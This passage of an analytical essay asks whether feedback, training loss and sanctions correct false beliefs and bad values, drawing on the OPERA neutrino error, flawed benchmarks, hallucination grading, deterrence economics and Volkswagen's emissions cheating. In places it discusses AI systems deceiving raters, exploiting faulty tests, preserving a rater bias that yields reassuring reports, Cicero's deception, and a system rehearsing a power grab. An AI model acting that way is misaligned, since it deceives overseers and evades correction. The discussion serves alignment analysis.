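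Other researchers disagreed about how common such beliefs are. Wilson and Lynn (2010) think people rely heavily on useful falsehoods but consider positive illusions a weak example. Millikan (2010) doubts that even positive illusions meet the criteria for an evolved false belief. Sperber (2009), in *Culturally transmitted misbeliefs*, points out that people acquire most of their false beliefs from one another, and argues that few if any of these are adaptations. Liddle and Shackelford (2009), in *Are beliefs the proper targets of adaptationist analyses?*, object that the meaning of "adaptive" shifts during the argument. McKay and Dennett replied in *Our evolving beliefs about evolved misbelief* that some of the doubters were too attached to the presumption that false beliefs are harmful.

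Whether evolution selected a false belief or merely failed to eliminate it hardly matters, though, to the claim about reality's feedback. In either case, a driver can keep his high opinion of himself as long as he rarely crashes and can blame someone else when he does. McKay and Dennett think true beliefs still aid survival more than false ones in most circumstances.

The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007) that a mistaken vote has almost no expected cost to the person who casts it. Suppose a tariff would cost a voter $1,000, but he votes for it because he believes it would make him richer. If his vote has one chance in ten million of deciding the result, his mistake costs him, on average, a hundredth of a cent. If he enjoys the belief at all, he has no selfish reason to examine it. A similar mistake in his own business would cost him the full $1,000,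 so he will probably check his beliefs there. Millions of voters like him may get their tariff and all end up poorer, yet none of them could have prevented it alone by knowing better.

Caplan relies partly on surveys in which the public and economists give systematically different answers about topics like trade. Economists could share a bias, so the gap doesn't prove that the public is wrong. The arithmetic also changes if the voter cares about everyone else as much as himself. If the tariff would cost each of 100 million people $1,000, his mistake then has an expected cost of $10,000, and he has good reason to check. So how much an error matters to its holder depends on what he values. An agent that doesn't care about other people has little reason to correct its false beliefs about what is good for them, unless those beliefs also keep it from getting something it wants.

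### Feedback that is late, noisy or biased

People sometimes act on a belief and care about the result, but learn little from it. The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished "kind" learning environments, where feedback is accurate and reliable, from "wicked" ones, where it is missing or misleading. According to Learning Spy's *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015), his example of someone in a kind environment is a meteorologist. If she forecasts rain for tomorrow, she will know by tomorrow night whether she was right.

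In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust only if the environment is regular enough to provide reliable cues and the expert has had long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Kahneman had studied errors of judgement and Klein the skill of people such as fire commanders, and they had expected to disagree about intuition. Nurses in one neonatal intensive care unit met both conditions. They could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. By contrast, political experts in a long study by Philip Tetlock were no better at long-term forecasts than untrained newspaper readers.

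The smaller the difference a learner is trying to detect, the more feedback she needs. With 100 results, luck alone typically moves an observed success rate about five percentage points up or down. A hundred results are therefore roughly enough to tell a 60% success rate from a 50% one, but telling 51% from 50% takes about 10,000. A weather forecaster gets 100 results in little more than three months. An executive who buys one company a year would need a century, and by then the business would have changed so much that her early results no longer applied.

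Even good statistics may not reduce a person's confidence. In the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would perform. Figures from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he still felt that he understood each new candidate. Kahneman and Klein conclude that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, because people can't tell from how an intuition feels whether it comes from skill. They also found that many professionals are skilled at only part of their job. An auditor who is good at checking unpaid invoices may be bad at spotting fraud, and her success with invoices can make her overconfident about fraud.

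Feedback can also be plentiful but one-sided. A college admissions officer sees how the students she accepted perform, but not how the ones she rejected would have performed. A doctor who gives every patient the same treatment can't see who would have recovered without it, which is partly why bloodletting lasted for centuries. Taking more readings from a faulty instrument may not reveal the error either.

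### Beliefs that make themselves true

One of Hogarth's examples of a wicked environment, which Kahneman and Klein retell, is the hospital ward of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that certain patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he gave them the disease. His forecasts would have had a low log loss, the penalty from the previous section, even though he was wrong about why the patients fell ill.

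A simple experiment would have exposed the mistake. Suppose he had predicted typhoid in twenty patients, and a colleague had picked ten of them at random for him to examine. If he had a gift for diagnosis, typhoid would have been about equally common in both groups, but if his hands were spreading it, it would have been much more common among the patients he touched. He had no reason to run this test, because his predictions kept coming true.

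A false belief can go uncorrected when acting on it makes it true. In a bank run, depositors hear that a sound bank is about to fail, rush to withdraw their money and thereby ruin it. Their prediction came true, so they have no failed prediction to learn from, and those who withdrew early even did well by believing the rumour. Similarly, an employer who never promotes women because he thinks they won't stay long may find that they leave. The more power an agent has over its surroundings, the more such beliefs it can hold without noticing, because it can bring about more of what it expects.

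### What a better learner could still get wrong

Outside these exceptions, reality corrects a large class of beliefs, those that guide action, face frequent tests and fail in ways that the believer can see and has reason to care about. Volunteers in experiments have worn lenses that turn their view upside down or distort it. McKay and Dennett report that they blunder about at first, but within a few days most of what they do looks effortless again. Every step and every reach for a cup tests them. In Bushnaq's example of the biased logarithm, the model likewise needs the number for its bridge and can compare it with other results.

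A more capable learner could also remove many of the exceptions by exploring deliberately. If the gambler made herself play machine B 100 times before applying her old rule, the chance that she would ever abandon B would fall from 67% to about 3.5%. If 100 gamblers played B once each and shared their results, they would have the same evidence after one round. Many copies of an AI system could do the same if their developer let them pool what they learned. A learner that understood the typhoid problem could examine people at random.

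Careful analysis can also extract more from noisy feedback. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, most of them in clinical psychology and medicine, that compared experts' judgements with those of mechanical rules. The rules did better in 63 studies and the experts in 8, with no difference in the other 65. The main reason seems to be that rules weigh weak clues more consistently than people do. But a better method of combining clues doesn't help when none of them are useful.

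Some errors will remain because correcting them isn't worthwhile. Rothschild's shopkeeper already follows the best policy, so being cleverer would not save him from every mistake. This is a small problem for the argument about AI, which requires a capable system to correct only the false beliefs that stand in the way of its goals. An ambitious system could be very good at getting what it wants while keeping many trivial false beliefs.

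Events that happen only once are a more serious difficulty, because nobody can repeat them to find out how much of the outcome was luck. Kahneman and Klein ask readers to imagine the twentieth century if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The century would surely have gone very differently, but no one can say how. A capable learner can still test parts of a new situation, as an engineer tests a beam before building the bridge. Such tests work well if she knows how the parts will behave together, but much less well for a war or a new kind of economy.

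Reality is especially likely to leave false beliefs about irreversible events uncorrected, because the learner may not survive the test. To be 95% confident that a procedure has less than a 1% chance of disaster, an experimenter needs about 300 trials in a row without one. She can't safely run them if a single disaster would kill her. If she wrongly thinks the procedure is deadly, she will never try it and never find out. She may also wrongly think a deadly procedure is safe, and find out only when it is too late to use the knowledge.

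Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that AI developers will have to get alignment right on the first attempt with a system powerful enough to kill everyone, because nobody would be left to learn from a failure. If he is right, reality would not correct their false belief that such a system was safe until it was too late. A system that planned to seize power would face a similar difficulty. It could rehearse parts of the plan in simulations, but it could fully test its belief that the plan would work only by attempting it.

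## Does reality judge a learner directly or only through measurements?

The strongest objection to the claimed difference between beliefs and values starts from the fact that only the loss function corrects a language model in training. A gambler who is wrong about a slot machine loses money, but the model loses nothing when it is wrong.

1a3orn, the commenter who objected to Bensinger in section one, asked him to imagine that half of a model's training examples and half of its test examples are about doing the right thing. Training would then correct the model for wrong preferences just as it does for false beliefs, so its developers should expect it to learn to act as they like. A commenter on a list of arguments compiled by the alignment researcher Ramana Kumar made the same point.

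Someone replied to the second commenter with Yudkowsky's point that a model can also raise its ratings by deceiving the raters. That is true, but it doesn't by itself show a difference between values and facts, because measurements of facts can be wrong too.

### What a failed prediction leaves open

Another participant in the exchange with Bensinger observed that a person without pain receptors would burn himself far worse on a hot stove. The stove damages his hand whether or not he feels it, but he has to feel or see the burn to learn from it. Reality can harm a learner directly, but it corrects his beliefs only through some kind of instrument, such as his nerves or eyes, which may be faulty.

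The French physicist Pierre Duhem described the resulting problem in 1906. A scientist never derives a prediction from one hypothesis alone. She also assumes that her thermometer is accurate, that her sample is pure and so on. If H is the hypothesis, A₁, A₂ and the rest are these other assumptions, and O is the predicted observation, her reasoning is:

if H, A₁, A₂ … are all true, then O will happen

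O did not happen

so at least one of H, A₁, A₂ … is false

When a prediction fails, logic doesn't determine which of the beliefs behind it is wrong. The American philosopher W. V. Quine went further in 1951, arguing that people can keep any belief, whatever happens, by changing enough of their others. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem. In the nineteenth century, for example, Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory, assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury strayed too, they again assumed an unknown planet, which they named Vulcan, but it didn't exist. This time Newton's theory was wrong, and Einstein's replaced it.

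The sociologist Harry Collins argued in *Changing Order* (1985) that checking whether an instrument works can lead to circular reasoning. In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber announced that his large aluminium cylinders had detected gravitational waves, which are ripples in space. Other physicists built detectors and found nothing. They couldn't tell whose detectors worked without knowing whether there were waves to detect, and they couldn't know that without a working detector. Collins called this the experimenter's regress and concluded that settling the dispute required reputation and persuasion as well as data.

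Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher, replied that Weber's critics could break the circle. They sent pulses of known energy into their detectors and checked that the detectors registered them. They also found that Weber had reported matching signals from his own detector and another group's, although a time-zone mix-up meant the two recordings were about four hours apart. Collins answered that a test pulse is a good check only if gravitational waves affect the detector in a similar way. He was right that this is a further assumption, but the time-zone mix-up was an error whatever one believes about gravitational waves.

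### The neutrinos that seemed to beat light

The OPERA experiment shows how a team can trace an error of this kind. The team timed neutrinos, particles that pass easily through rock, as they travelled about 730 km from CERN, near Geneva, to the underground Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy. Light would take about 2.4 milliseconds to cover that distance. In September 2011 the team announced that the neutrinos had arrived 60 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) sooner than light would have, which would have contradicted Einstein's special theory of relativity. According to Physics World's *Doubts grow over superluminal neutrino result*, the team put the probability of a statistical fluke at one in a billion.

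That figure covers only random error, which tends to cancel out over many readings. A fault that shifts every reading by the same amount doesn't cancel out. The team could trust its distance, which it knew to within 20 cm, or less than a nanosecond at the speed of light. Its statistics were harder to trust, because CERN produced the neutrinos in bursts lasting 10.5 microseconds. The physicists couldn't tell when a particular neutrino had set out, so they had to compare the whole pattern of departures with the whole pattern of arrivals. Late in 2011 they repeated the measurement with very short bursts, which let them time neutrinos individually, and got the same answer. The physicist Matt Strassler notes that this ruled out an error in the data analysis, but both measurements depended on the same clock.

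The clock was underground and received its time from a GPS receiver on the surface through 8 km of optical fibre. The team measured the delay in the fibre in 2006 and 2007 but not again until December 2011, when it found that the fibre was badly connected. The time signal had been reaching the clock late, so the clock ran behind and recorded each neutrino as arriving too early. Scientific American's *Superluminal Neutrino Result Caused by Faulty Connection?* quotes the team's statement, which also reported a fault in the oscillator that kept time between GPS signals. The two faults could affect the result in opposite directions.

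Data from a neighbouring detector, LVD, then confirmed when the trouble had started. LVD was built to watch for exploding stars and stands about 160 metres from OPERA. The mountain above the laboratory is unusually thin in one direction, so a few muons, particles produced by cosmic rays, come in horizontally and cross both detectors. Agafonova, Antonioli and colleagues (2012), in *Determination of a time-shift in the OPERA set-up*, compared the times at which the two detectors had recorded 306 of these muons since 2007. A muon should always take the same time to travel between them. From August 2008 to December 2011, however, the difference between the recorded times was off by 73 nanoseconds, give or take 9, from its value before and after. LVD's three clocks had stayed in step with one another, so the fault was in OPERA. The comparison did not require neutrinos from CERN or knowledge of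 the distance to Geneva. The two teams had started matching their records to study large showers of cosmic rays.

The revised version of *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) corrected for the faults. By the new measurement, the neutrinos arrived 6.5 nanoseconds earlier than light would have, with uncertainties of about 7 nanoseconds from chance and 8 from the equipment. This result is consistent with neutrinos travelling at the speed of light.

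A small calculation shows why the muons were more useful than the repeated measurement, and why independent instruments can settle a question that no amount of data from one instrument can. Suppose a physicist had initially thought there was one chance in 100,000 that neutrinos outrun light by this much, and one in 100 that the clock had an unnoticed fault that would make them seem to. Either would explain the early arrivals, so after the announcement she should still favour a fault by 1,000 to 1. Repeating the measurement with the same clock would leave those odds unchanged, because a faulty clock would give the same answer again. Now suppose that a separate clock also showed the neutrinos arriving 60 nanoseconds early, and that the chance of its having a fault of the same size was one in 1,000. The odds would then be even, and a third separate clock would make them 1,000 to 1 in favour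 of faster-than-light neutrinos.

### Faulty tests and answer keys

Language models are also trained and tested through instruments, such as labels, answer keys and unit tests (short programs that check whether code works). SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems that developers long used to compare models. Experts had chosen them from 1,699 candidates, with three engineers reviewing each one to screen out faulty problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem and found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

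In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test required a function name, "get_annotation", that the problem description never mentioned, so it rejected good code that used any other name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description didn't ask for, such as fixes for three bugs when it described only one. Models can also pass for the wrong reason. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible, and in one case its written reasoning included details from the software's later release notes, so it had probably seen the answer in training. The auditors chose problems that a model often failed, so the share of all 500 problems with flaws is probably lower than the 59.4% found in the audit, but it is at least 16%.

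Even in mathematics, where an answer is either right or wrong, a test can contain errors. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the organisation found errors in 42% of them, so a model could be marked wrong for a correct answer. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338.

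Developers use both collections to evaluate models, and they also train models on tests and answer keys of the same kinds. What a model learns from a faulty test or key depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose 20% of the answers in a set of yes-or-no questions are wrong, scattered at random. A model that can't tell which ones are wrong gets its lowest log loss by giving the true answer a probability of 0.8, so it still favours the truth. But if the errors cover every question of one recognisable type, the model gets its lowest loss by giving the wrong answer to all questions of that type. The same is true of questions about chemistry and questions about kindness. A capable model may also learn to exploit a faulty test deliberately, which a later section covers.

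### Grading that rewards guessing

Even with a perfect answer key, a badly designed marking scheme can teach a model to state falsehoods. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) analyses why models confidently make things up. Part of the problem arises in the text-prediction stage of training. People's birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it has never seen. A result that goes back to Alan Turing uses the share of items that appear exactly once in a sample to estimate how much the sample has missed. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has just finished this stage should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every date in the text is correct.

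A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", but most tests discourage that. They award one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A model that guesses a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, so guessing scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined score answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know".

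OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on a set of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

o4-mini scores higher than the other model on accuracy alone, but it is wrong nearly three times as often. If one point were deducted for each wrong answer, o4-mini would score −51 per hundred questions and the other model −4.

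The general remedy is to choose a threshold t, deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, and tell the model so in advance. If its answer has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is:

expected score = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero, the score for "I don't know", only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.9, for example, a wrong answer loses nine points, so a model should answer only if it is more than 90% sure.

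*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment in which four leading models answered each of 4,326 questions twice and declined to answer when their two attempts disagreed. All four made fewer errors but also gave fewer right answers, so a developer who compared models by accuracy would have rejected the improvement.

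A model that bluffs may still have a good internal estimate of how likely it is to be right, so bad grading doesn't necessarily give it false beliefs. But such grading is a clear example of a signal that depends on the facts and still teaches the wrong conduct. 1a3orn's objection therefore applies in both directions, since developers can penalise bad conduct and can also accidentally reward false statements.

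### Why errors about facts are easier to find

Facts still have an advantage in training because most of them leave evidence in many places. The boiling point of alcohol appears in textbooks, safety sheets and distillers' notes, and it affects how a still behaves, so a misprint in one table conflicts with everything else. People can find mistakes in an answer key the same way, since anyone who can derive the right answer has evidence against the key without trusting whoever wrote it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that by May 2026 an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, though people hadn't finished checking them.

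The advantage has limits. An obscure person's birthday may leave only one trace. Popular myths appear in many texts, and predicting the next word rewards a model for repeating a myth wherever people would have written it, although the model may also learn from other texts that the myth is false. People also have to look for errors. SWE-bench Verified was in use for a year and a half before the audit, which took a great deal of skilled work.

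Developers also have several kinds of evidence about what people value, including ratings, purchases, laws, later regrets and reports of happiness. But all of it comes from human judgement and behaviour, and people share many weaknesses. If graders mark answers out of 100, and each has a random error of about 10 points, averaging 10,000 graders reduces that error to a tenth of a point. But if they all give flattering answers 5 points too many, the average will also be 5 points too high. Asking more people doesn't remove this bias, just as timing more neutrinos with the same clock didn't help OPERA. As section one explained, Yudkowsky expects a model that predicts such ratings well to learn the bias too.

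When the kinds of evidence conflict, it is also harder to tell which is faulty. A smoker may buy cigarettes, enjoy each one, say he wants to quit, and later regret that he didn't. A participant in the discussion of Kumar's list pointed out that psychologists have spent decades looking for a measure of what people want, and that all current measures have known faults. OPERA's physicists agreed about what a correct clock would show, but people don't agree in the same way about which of the smoker's wishes should count.

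Another participant answered that people contradict themselves mainly in borderline cases, and reliably say that they don't want to be killed. Developers can therefore use something like the test pulses in Franklin's reply to Collins, by checking raters on cases where the right answer is obvious and discarding those who fail. But Collins's doubt about test pulses applies here too. A rater who spots every obvious lie may miss a subtle one, and a more capable model can produce more answers whose flaws raters can't see. A later section discusses how badly a measure fails when a system optimises it.

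1a3orn is right about the training period, when nothing in the procedure favours true beliefs over good values. The data on facts is generally better than the data on values, but only by degree, and developers can narrow the gap by improving their evidence about values.

### Who repairs the instrument after training?

The objection is much weaker once training has ended and no loss function corrects either beliefs or values. Suppose a system runs a chemical plant with a thermometer that reads five degrees too low, and its batches spoil. It can check the thermometer against another one, or against the boiling point of water, and correct the readings. Like the doctor and the poisoner with their test strip, it has reason to do this whatever its goal.

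Now suppose the raters who trained the learner gave higher marks to reassuring reports, and it came to want its managers to feel reassured. It may later work out exactly how the raters went wrong, but its plans for reassuring people work well, so the mistake hasn't harmed anything it cares about. If it also wants high ratings, it even has a reason to preserve the mistake.

A system that wanted to do what people want, and treated ratings as imperfect evidence of it, would have a reason to look for errors in its own training. A biased rater would then be like the faulty thermometer. The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed building machines along these lines in *Human Compatible* (2019). But Bushnaq's reply applies here too, since the developers would have to instil that wish using the same fallible raters. The system would also still face Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of inferring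 wants from behaviour.

Developers can also resume training after a model's release, and the loss function will then correct its values again, as 1a3orn says. But they first have to notice that the old ratings were wrong. Managers have a reason to check the thermometer if their plant keeps producing spoiled batches, but they have little reason to check the raters if they keep getting reassuring reports.

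## Do sanctions respond to harm or to what people notice?

People may not need to correct bad values if they can make bad conduct unprofitable. The economist Robin Hanson argued along these lines in 2009. He pointed out that someone choosing a country to retire to would look for low prices, people she liked and few thieves, rather than go by how its citizens answered a survey about values. Similarly, he thought people needn't care much what future robots want as long as the robots obey the law and trade for it, even if they become so capable that humans have only their savings to live on.

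In a follow-up, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson adds that strangers with very different values already mostly live in peace through trade, contracts, law and treaties. He doesn't claim that robots' values make no difference, but he would have robots and people live among each other and use the same institutions, which would presumably give robots a stake in the law that protects people. He writes that keeping the peace on a large scale depends on "our ways to make commitments and to monitor key acts", so his case depends on how much people can see.

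Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, proposes using the law to teach AI systems how to behave as well as to judge their conduct. Developers would train them on statutes and court cases so that they learned duties such as a lawyer's loyalty to a client. This is partly a proposal for instilling values, so it faces the difficulties of training that earlier sections described. Boeglin also considers penalties, and notes that they work only if they outweigh the reward for misconduct. Meta trained a program called Cicero to play the board game Diplomacy honestly, but it deceived other players on its way to winning. Boeglin suggests that it might have stayed honest if it had received no reward for wins gained by deception, but someone would still have had to detect the deception in order to withhold the reward.

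Since nobody can obey every law, Boeglin would let AI systems concentrate on laws that authorities regularly enforce with meaningful penalties. This is sensible for jaywalking, but a system that strictly followed this approach would be least careful about the harms that authorities seldom catch. But Boeglin also wants AI systems to have ethical commitments beyond the law. He disagrees with the legal scholar Bryan Casey, who expects companies to build robots that minimise liability instead of maximising morality.

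A third group of optimists relies on developers more than courts. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reply to Yudkowsky and Soares that engineers made cars and planes safe by releasing them and fixing the problems they observed, and that OpenAI has made its models more controllable in the same way. They add that people rarely, if ever, catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone. That is evidence against such plots, but its strength depends on how likely people would be to catch one.

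### When does an offence pay?

The standard economic model of deterrence comes from Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Becker assumed that people commit an offence if they expect to do better from it than from using their time and money in other ways. Criminals needn't have unusual motives, because their costs and benefits may simply differ from other people's. Let Y be what an offender gains, f the penalty in money, p the probability of conviction and U(x) how much he values having x. Then:

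expected utility = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

If every dollar matters equally to him, this comes to Y − p × f. He therefore offends when his gain is greater than the probability of conviction times the penalty. The harm to his victims isn't in the formula, so it affects his decision only if he cares about them, or if it changes the penalty or the chance of a conviction.

Suppose a factory owner can save $100,000 by emptying a tank of solvent into a river instead of paying for its disposal. The solvent would do $500,000 of damage downstream. Inspectors catch one dumper in five, and the fine is $1 million. His expected fine is $200,000, so he pays for disposal even though he doesn't care about the river.

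Now suppose he can lay a hidden pipe for $30,000 that cuts the chance of a conviction to 5%. Dumping then has an expected cost of $30,000 + 0.05 × $1 million, or $80,000, so he lays the pipe and comes out $20,000 ahead on average. The pipe hides the solvent but doesn't make it less poisonous, so the damage downstream is still $500,000.

Legislators could raise the fine to $1.5 million, which would make the pipe a bad bargain. But for $75,000 he could hire someone to dump the solvent at night and forge the disposal records, leaving only a 1% chance of conviction. His expected costs are:

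| What he does | Fine of $1 million | Fine of $1.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Proper disposal | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Dumps openly | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| Hidden pipe | $80,000 | $105,000 |
| Night dumping and forged records | $85,000 | $90,000 |

The higher fine makes him hide the dumping better instead of stopping. Inspectors used to catch one in twenty dumpers like him, and now they catch one in a hundred. A fine of more than $2.5 million would deter him if he had that much to lose.

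Becker's reasoning seems to favour huge fines and few inspectors. *Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections* explains that a regulator can lower the chance of detection, raise the fine to match and get the same compliance for less money. Malik's *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* (1990) showed that the highest possible fine isn't necessarily best when offenders can spend money on avoiding it. Eric Langlais extended Malik's model and found that harsher policies can lead to fewer arrests and more crimes. Becker reports that judges and others with experience of the courts commonly believed that the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity, though he knew of no prominent theory that explained why.

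### How much harm goes unnoticed?

Before a harmful act leads to a penalty, somebody normally has to notice the harm, trace it to the person responsible and get an authority to act. If each step succeeded half the time, only one harmful act in eight would lead to a penalty.

Medical injuries are easy to miss because the victims are usually ill already. *Relation between malpractice claims and adverse events due to negligence* (Localio, Lawthers and Brennan, 1991) matched the medical records of a random sample of 31,429 patients hospitalized in New York in 1984 with the state's data on malpractice claims. Two physicians had independently reviewed the injuries caused by treatment and judged whether the care was negligent, as *The nature of adverse events in hospitalized patients* (1991) describes. Negligent care had injured 280 of the patients, and 8 of those filed a claim. After weighting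 the sample to represent the state, the paper estimates that 1.53% of patients injured by negligence filed a claim (95% confidence interval 0 to 3.2%).

They also estimated that the state had 27,179 negligent injuries and 3,570 malpractice claims, or 7.6 injuries for each claim. This ratio overstates the law's accuracy, because most of the claims in the sample didn't match any negligent injury the reviewers had found. The Doctors Company, a malpractice insurer with an interest in the subject, adds in its critique *Harvard Study Continues to Distort Healthcare Quality Debate* that the reviewers saw no evidence of medical injury in 26 of the 51 claims.

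Reviewers who work from records can misjudge what happened at the bedside, and a careless doctor may lose colleagues' respect or a hospital post without ever facing a claim. But there were only 8 claims from 280 patients, so even if the reviewers made moderate errors, a negligent doctor would usually have escaped a claim, and a careful doctor could still have faced one.

Corporate fraud is harder to count because the people committing it try to keep it out of the records. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen to estimate how much goes undetected. Andersen had audited about a fifth of large American public companies, including the energy company Enron. After the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, and journalists and investors searched those clients' accounts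 for similar fraud.

The researchers looked at frauds that had begun before this extra scrutiny, so it couldn't have deterred them. Let F be the share of companies committing fraud, d the usual chance of detection and D the chance under extra scrutiny. If Andersen's clients were no more fraudulent than other companies, then:

frauds revealed at other companies ÷ frauds revealed at Andersen's clients = (F × d) ÷ (F × D) = d ÷ D

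Since D can't be more than 1, d can't be more than this ratio. The best estimate of the ratio is 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45, so at least two in three frauds seem to have gone undetected in normal times. Dyck and colleagues estimate that 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year. Using earlier research, they put the average loss at 25% of a company's share value when a fraud is detected and 11% when it isn't, so undetected frauds still do harm.

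The method works only if Andersen's clients were typical, and earlier studies found that they were no more likely than other companies to have to correct their accounts. "Fraud" here means alleged fraud, because companies settled the cases before a court could rule on anyone's intent. If suspicious investors sued Andersen's former clients over minor problems, the calculation would make normal detection look worse than it was.

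Air pollution monitoring shows how the same polluters behave with and without an observer, a comparison neither study makes. Many American air monitors take readings only one day in six, on a schedule announced in advance. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to show that the air was significantly dirtier on the other five days. Polluters cut their emissions on monitored days, especially when pollution was high and the city was in danger of breaking federal rules. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped arrange the cuts.

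The six-day schedule makes this good evidence because the monitored day moves through the whole week, so quiet Sundays can't explain the difference. There is also no reason to expect the weather to follow a six-day cycle. According to Resources' *Satellites Can Supplement the Clean Air Act's Land-Based Air Monitoring Network*, firms face high costs if regulators classify their area as too polluted, and fine particles can move away quickly enough for a brief cut in emissions to work. The American Economic Association's summary of the research links the places with the largest gaps to wood products and mining.

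More recent figures are consistent with this, though they are weaker evidence. Oil & Gas Watch's *EPA study* (2026) describes a report by the inspector general of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which enforces the federal limits. Soot rose by about 4% when some daily monitors stopped working, and by 9% at sites that take readings every third day. Smoke or a power cut might both stop a monitor and worsen the air, so polluters may not be responsible for the whole increase.

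### Volkswagen's laboratory test

Starting with the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold Americans diesel cars that it advertised as clean. Regulators limited the cars' emissions of nitrogen oxides, gases that irritate the lungs and help form smog. They checked compliance mainly in a laboratory, by running cars on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's software detected the test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel. It ran the pollution controls fully during the test and turned them down on the road.

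Volkswagen's engineers had learned a lot about engines from physical feedback. If they had misunderstood the chemistry, their own exhaust readings would have exposed the mistake. They also understood the emissions test well, and their trick worked because they were right about both. But regulators based their approval on the exhaust in the laboratory. On the road, the extra nitrogen oxides harmed people who breathed them, but did not make the cars run or sell any worse.

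The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, hoped to show European regulators that diesel cars could meet America's stricter limits, and wasn't looking for fraud when its tests revealed the discrepancy. It hired engineers at West Virginia University, who put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. In 2014 they reported that a Volkswagen Jetta had emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit. Both Volkswagens had passed the standard test in a laboratory run by California's regulator.

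Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update. California's regulator tested the updated cars and found that they still polluted too much. American officials then threatened to withhold approval from the 2016 models. In September 2015 the company admitted that it had installed software to cheat emissions tests. About 11 million cars worldwide had the cheating software, and fines, refunds and settlements have since cost Volkswagen more than $30 billion.

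Like the muons that revealed OPERA's clock fault, the portable equipment didn't share the weakness of the official test. In Becker's terms, a $30 billion penalty doesn't deter people who think they have almost no chance of being caught, and for about six years Volkswagen's managers had little reason to think otherwise.

### Who else is watching?

Official inspectors are only some of the people who notice misconduct. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied every reported fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They found that detection relied on employees, journalists and industry regulators as well as the more obvious candidates, namely investors, auditors and the federal securities regulator. People were more likely to come forward if they had access to inside information or could earn a reward. A better reputation seemed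 to be a weak motive, except for journalists covering large cases.

This makes sanctions more effective, because a company that deceives its auditor can still be exposed by its bookkeeper. But a study of reported frauds can't show how many went unreported. The same researchers' estimate from the Andersen case, which covers roughly the same years, suggests that most frauds escaped all these observers.

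Companies can profit from exposing a rival's lies, a motive that bookkeepers may lack. American law lets a company sue a competitor over false advertising, including claims that customers would never check. Rivals are less likely to expose a secret that benefits them all, such as a price-fixing cartel.

People who deal with one another repeatedly have many chances to notice cheating. Suppose a grain merchant sends a baker a short sack every month, and the baker weighs one sack in twenty. The chance that he catches the merchant within two years is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%. If the baker's business is worth much more to the merchant than the missing grain, the merchant does better to deal honestly. The merchant has far less to fear if he cheats once, on a very large order, and then retires.

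Inspections can improve without becoming more frequent. If air monitors had a one-in-six chance of running each day, a factory that polluted every day for 30 days would have only a 0.4% chance, (5/6)³⁰, of avoiding every reading. Under the announced schedule, a factory can pollute on 25 days out of 30 and avoid every reading. Satellites also collect data on the days between, which makes the schedule less useful to polluters.

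Inspectors may also need to be checked. China handed its air monitoring stations to six national equipment suppliers to keep local interests from tampering with the readings. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* compares the stations' reports with satellite measurements, and its title suggests a risk that outside firms will also fall under the influence of those they monitor.

### When do sanctions follow harm closely?

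A restaurant that serves bad oysters is likely to be punished for it. Its customers fall ill within days, often know what they ate and where, and have good reason to complain. The owner can't easily hide the illness and could lose years of future business. A factory that releases a chemical that causes cancer thirty years later is much less likely to be punished, because its victims may never connect their illness with the factory and the managers responsible will probably have retired.

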